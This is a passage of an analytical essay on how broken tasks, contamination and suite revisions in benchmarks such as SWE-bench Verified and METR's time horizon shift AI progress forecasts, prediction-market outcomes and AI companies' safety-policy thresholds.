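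*Checking in on AI-2027* grades the forecast more favorably. It counts 80% for Opus 4.1 in August and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, which is three points short and a month late. These scores probably come from runs in which the model makes several attempts and a program picks one, since Anthropic's headline score for Opus 4.1 was 74.5%. A commenter on the July post noted that such methods had raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 70.3% before the forecast and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80.2% after it. By that measure, AI had made two thirds of the predicted gain by July. The footnote did not specify which kind of score the forecast used.

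Broken tasks also affect what the miss shows. OpenAI counted 82 broken tasks, and a system that fails all of them can score at most 83.6%. To reach 85%, a system would have to pass all 418 sound tasks and at least seven broken ones. If it passed only 95% of the sound tasks, it would have to pass 28 broken ones.

A rough calculation shows how such a ceiling bends a trend. According to another commenter, Claude Sonnet models rose from 33.4% in June 2024 to 62.3% in February 2025. Extending that rise by six months, to the end of August, gives different answers depending on the scale:

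| Method | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| Same gain in percentage points each month | 84% |
| Same gain in log-odds each month | 80% |
| Same gain in log-odds on sound tasks, with every broken task failed | 75% |

The first method almost exactly reproduces AI 2027's forecast, and the third almost exactly reproduces the record. The match is partly luck, because the line runs through only two points and models did pass some broken tasks. But it shows that the forecast could have missed by ten points even with steady progress on the sound tasks.

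The ceiling cannot account for the whole miss. The record was almost nine points below 83.6%, so the best models must also have failed sound tasks. Later models passed both marks, and Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% in Vals AI's tests, so 83.6% was not a fixed limit.

AI 2027 had also predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, but the record in July was 45.2%. The July post suggested that if such milestones took twice as long as predicted, self-improving AI would arrive in 2029 instead of 2027. The co-author accepted only a slight shift toward later dates. That seems more reasonable, because two scores, one of them on a benchmark with a known ceiling, are weak evidence for doubling a two-year timeline. The OSWorld record had risen to 72.6% by the end of 2025.

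### Betting on a named benchmark

Other forecasters expected even higher scores on Verified. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, surveyed 421 people about AI progress in 2025. According to Epoch AI, which helped grade the answers, the median forecast for the best score at the end of the year was 88%. The forecasting site Metaculus asked the same question in *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), and the ten people who answered in February 2025 gave a median forecast of 94.2%.

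| Forecast | Score | Broken tasks a system must pass, at minimum |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, for mid-2025 | 85% | 7 of 82 |
| AI Digest survey, for the end of 2025 | 88% | 22 of 82 |
| Ten Metaculus forecasters, for the end of 2025 | 94.2% | 53 of 82 |
| Actual record at the end of 2025 | 80.9% | 0 of 82 |

Epoch AI doubted that flawed tasks had kept the record near 80%, because estimates put the share of faulty tasks at 5% to 10% and because it had found that at least one model had solved each of 87% of the tasks. OpenAI's later audit makes it more plausible that flawed tasks were the cause. However, 87% is more than the 83.6% of tasks that the audit did not find broken, which implies that some model had passed tasks OpenAI considers broken.

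The survey's question also ran as a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The rules of *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* are unusually detailed:

- Any scaffold and tools are allowed, as long as they give the AI no systematic unfair advantage over people, such as internet access that people lack.
- The computing power for a task may not cost more than paying a person to do it equally well.
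- A system may not submit several solutions and let the hidden tests choose the best one.
- If contamination has substantially raised a score, the score "will be accordingly adjusted or disqualified".

The market's rules do not cover subsets or revised versions of the benchmark. One trader complained that OpenAI reported scores on 477 of the 500 tasks. The missing tasks could have decided the market if GPT-5's 74.9% had remained the record, because one answer covered 70% to 75% and the next covered 75% to 85%. GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks could have fallen in either range.

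The best entry on the leaderboard at the end of 2025 would have scored between 62% and 68% with the SWE-ABS tests. If the maintainers had adopted those tests before the deadline, the winning answer could have been 60% to 70%, which had a market probability of 0.9%.

The contamination rule would also have been hard to apply. OpenAI published its memorization tests in February 2026, after the deadline, and Epoch AI used the unadjusted 80.9% for grading. When Chen and colleagues disguised the projects, other models' scores on the full benchmark fell by 6 to 11 points. Subtracting even 6.0 points from the 80.9% record gives 74.9%, which changes the winning answer.

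Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* at least describes Verified as a 500-task benchmark. A score of 95% on OpenAI's 477 tasks could mean anything from 90.6% to 95.2% on the full list, depending on the results for the other 23 tasks, so that score alone would not show whether AI had reached the target.

### From five hours to a month

Many forecasts of more distant events rely on METR's time horizon. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* predicts when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extends METR's trend. The other starts from the saturation of RE-Bench, the set of research problems that had a large effect on Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, as calling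 METR's measure the best available benchmark "for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

The result depends heavily on which doubling time a forecaster uses. On TH1.1, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, or 31 times as long, which is almost exactly five doublings. The dates below count from Opus 4.5's release in late November 2025:

| Suite and period | Doubling time | Days to a one-month horizon | Date |
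|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, since 2023 | 165 days | 820 | February 2028 |
| TH1.1, since 2023 | 131 | 650 | September 2027 |
| TH1, since 2024 | 109 | 540 | May 2027 |
| TH1.1, since 2024 | 89 | 440 | February 2027 |

The first and last dates are about 380 days apart. Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 with the same starting year makes the date 170 days earlier, and then starting the trend in 2024 makes it another 210 days earlier. If the starting year is changed first, that change accounts for 280 days and the change of suite for 100. Either way, the starting year matters more than the suite. Sampling error matters about as much. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives a forecast of 530 to 800 days.

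METR's November update provides an early check. If GPT-6 Astra's working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the horizon has doubled 2.9 times in less than a year, which puts the doubling time at 124 days or less. If the move to TH2 raised estimates by as much as the move to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's, the doubling time could be as long as 157 days. This is evidence against the slowest row of the table, but not against the other three.

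### Reactions to the faster trend

After METR published TH1.1, some forecasters concluded that time horizons were growing tenfold each year, which means doubling every 110 days. Under TH1.1, growth is 6.9-fold a year measured since 2023 and about 17-fold a year measured since 2024. The tenfold figure is a compromise between these two rates rather than a result from the new suite.

A faster measured trend did not always lead to a faster forecast. One argument was that AI companies had sped up progress by rapidly scaling reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. By this reasoning, progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, because the training would already use a large share of the companies' computing power and they could no longer expand it so quickly.

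Cotra revised a forecast because of a single new model. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In March, after METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. If growth is measured from Opus 4.5, the first forecast implies a doubling time of about 185 days and the second about 95 days.

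The estimate for Opus 4.6 was weak evidence for such a change because its interval was so wide. But Cotra also cited work outside METR's suite, including a web browser and a C compiler written by agents, projects that would take a person weeks or months. These examples don't depend on how METR chose or timed its tasks, although Cotra describes them as extremely well-specified.

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* warned that markets were also moving on small changes in such estimates, and that a few small tweaks to METR's tests might have meaningfully changed the result.

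### Benchmarks in safety policies

OpenAI uses benchmark results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, but the policy's thresholds describe abilities, not scores. In the 2023 version, a model reached the "high" level for biological and similar weapons if, for example, it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training. Staff have to judge what a score implies about an ability, so correcting one benchmark does not automatically move a model across a threshold.

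Overly strict tests can make a dangerous model look less capable than it is, so a company may release it with too few safeguards. Weak tests and leaked answers can overstate a model's capabilities, which may lead the company to take unnecessary precautions.

Safety policies also change between versions. AI Digest's survey included questions on whether OpenAI would raise its risk level in each of four areas during 2025. The levels rose in three, but the question about the fourth, persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI removed that category in April.

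Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, has a threshold that depends directly on a trend. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the July 2026 version. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes, or expects to observe, overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

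This test needs two slopes and a starting date, so the choice of years again affects the result. If the earlier period was unusually slow, normal progress afterward looks like acceleration.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure such a speed-up. METR spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment.

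The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR repeated the calculation with other reasonable analysis choices and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Like the public index, AECI combines many benchmarks, so a faulty revision to any one of them has less effect on the score.

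Errors that most of the benchmarks share remain, and their effect on the ratio depends on when they occur. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 a year before. Here is what some invented errors would mean for a measured ratio of 1.9:

| Error in the index | True ratio |
|---|---|
| Adds 3 points a year, only since October 2025 | 1.7 |
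| Adds 3 points a year in both periods | 2.1 |
| Hides 3 points of progress a year, only since October 2025 | 2.1 |
| Shrinks all gains by a fifth in both periods | 1.9 |

Leaked answers or better scaffolds could cause the first or second effect, and saturation could cause the third. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. dprkay points out that people build new benchmarks in response to new models, which might bias the index toward a straight line.

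The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including unreleased models raises it from about 1.7 to 1.9. The results for public models alone could also fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump and a change of slope, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one.

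METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier scores were too low, the 1.9 ratio overstates the acceleration.

nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. That would mean Anthropic did speed up, but not because of AI assistance, which challenges the second part of the threshold more than the first. The speed-up also appears in the public index, so it is less likely to be a peculiarity of Anthropic's own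 benchmarks.

### Evidence apart from benchmarks

Besides AECI, METR saw figures on training, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, as well as Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Based on this evidence, it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a part in late 2025.

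Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The redacted data may well support the estimate, but outsiders have to rely on the published index and METR's word.

Evidence that doesn't come from benchmarks can be poor too. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey on AI's ability to automate research because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because its own evaluations showed that the model could not do key parts of the work.

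The public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version described a factor above 2 as plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Reasonable analyses of AECI give values from 1.1 to 2.9, so the index is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

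In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra judged that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic then amended its filing on November 10 to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it counts expected as well as observed acceleration. A company can therefore act before its benchmark results are conclusive, but outsiders then have to assess a forecast they can't fully see.

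The uncertainty in the ratio grows in some conclusions drawn from it. Cotra estimates that software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress by itself, because growth in computing power supplies the rest. If experiments and researchers' labor contribute equally to finding improvements, effective labor must rise by the square of that speedup, or roughly six to nine times. Cotra guesses about ten, to allow for improvements becoming harder to find. Under the same assumptions as the six-to-nine estimate, METR's ratio of 1.4 implies about three times as much labor, and the range from 1.1 to 2.9 implies anywhere from 1.3 to 23 times as much.

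Several forecasters changed their views anyway. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly toward earlier dates for fully automated AI research, but only moderately toward the view that progress would then accelerate until it produced superintelligence.

### Where separate measures agree and disagree

Evidence that progress has sped up comes from several measures, not just AECI or any other single suite. Epoch AI fitted trends to four measures from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. In the best fit, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others, but several other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact rate. A revision of METR's tasks cannot explain faster growth on mathematics tests. However, the measures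 are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models.

Revenue depends less directly on benchmark design. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold each year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth speeds up even if neither company's growth accelerates.

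Data on everyday work inside AI companies suggest shorter time horizons and slower growth than benchmark trends do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated an 80% time horizon for the best model in September by converting index scores into METR's units. The result was 26.7 hours, 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

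Version drift could account for only part of that gap. Naam's conversion links two scales, and METR found that other ways of fitting its curve can change recent models' 80% horizons by a factor of two, far less than 133. A more likely cause is that METR's main suite consists of well-specified tasks that a program can grade, while real projects include vague requests and some that may be impossible. A faster trend on METR's tasks can therefore be real without showing that AI is improving as quickly in ordinary research.
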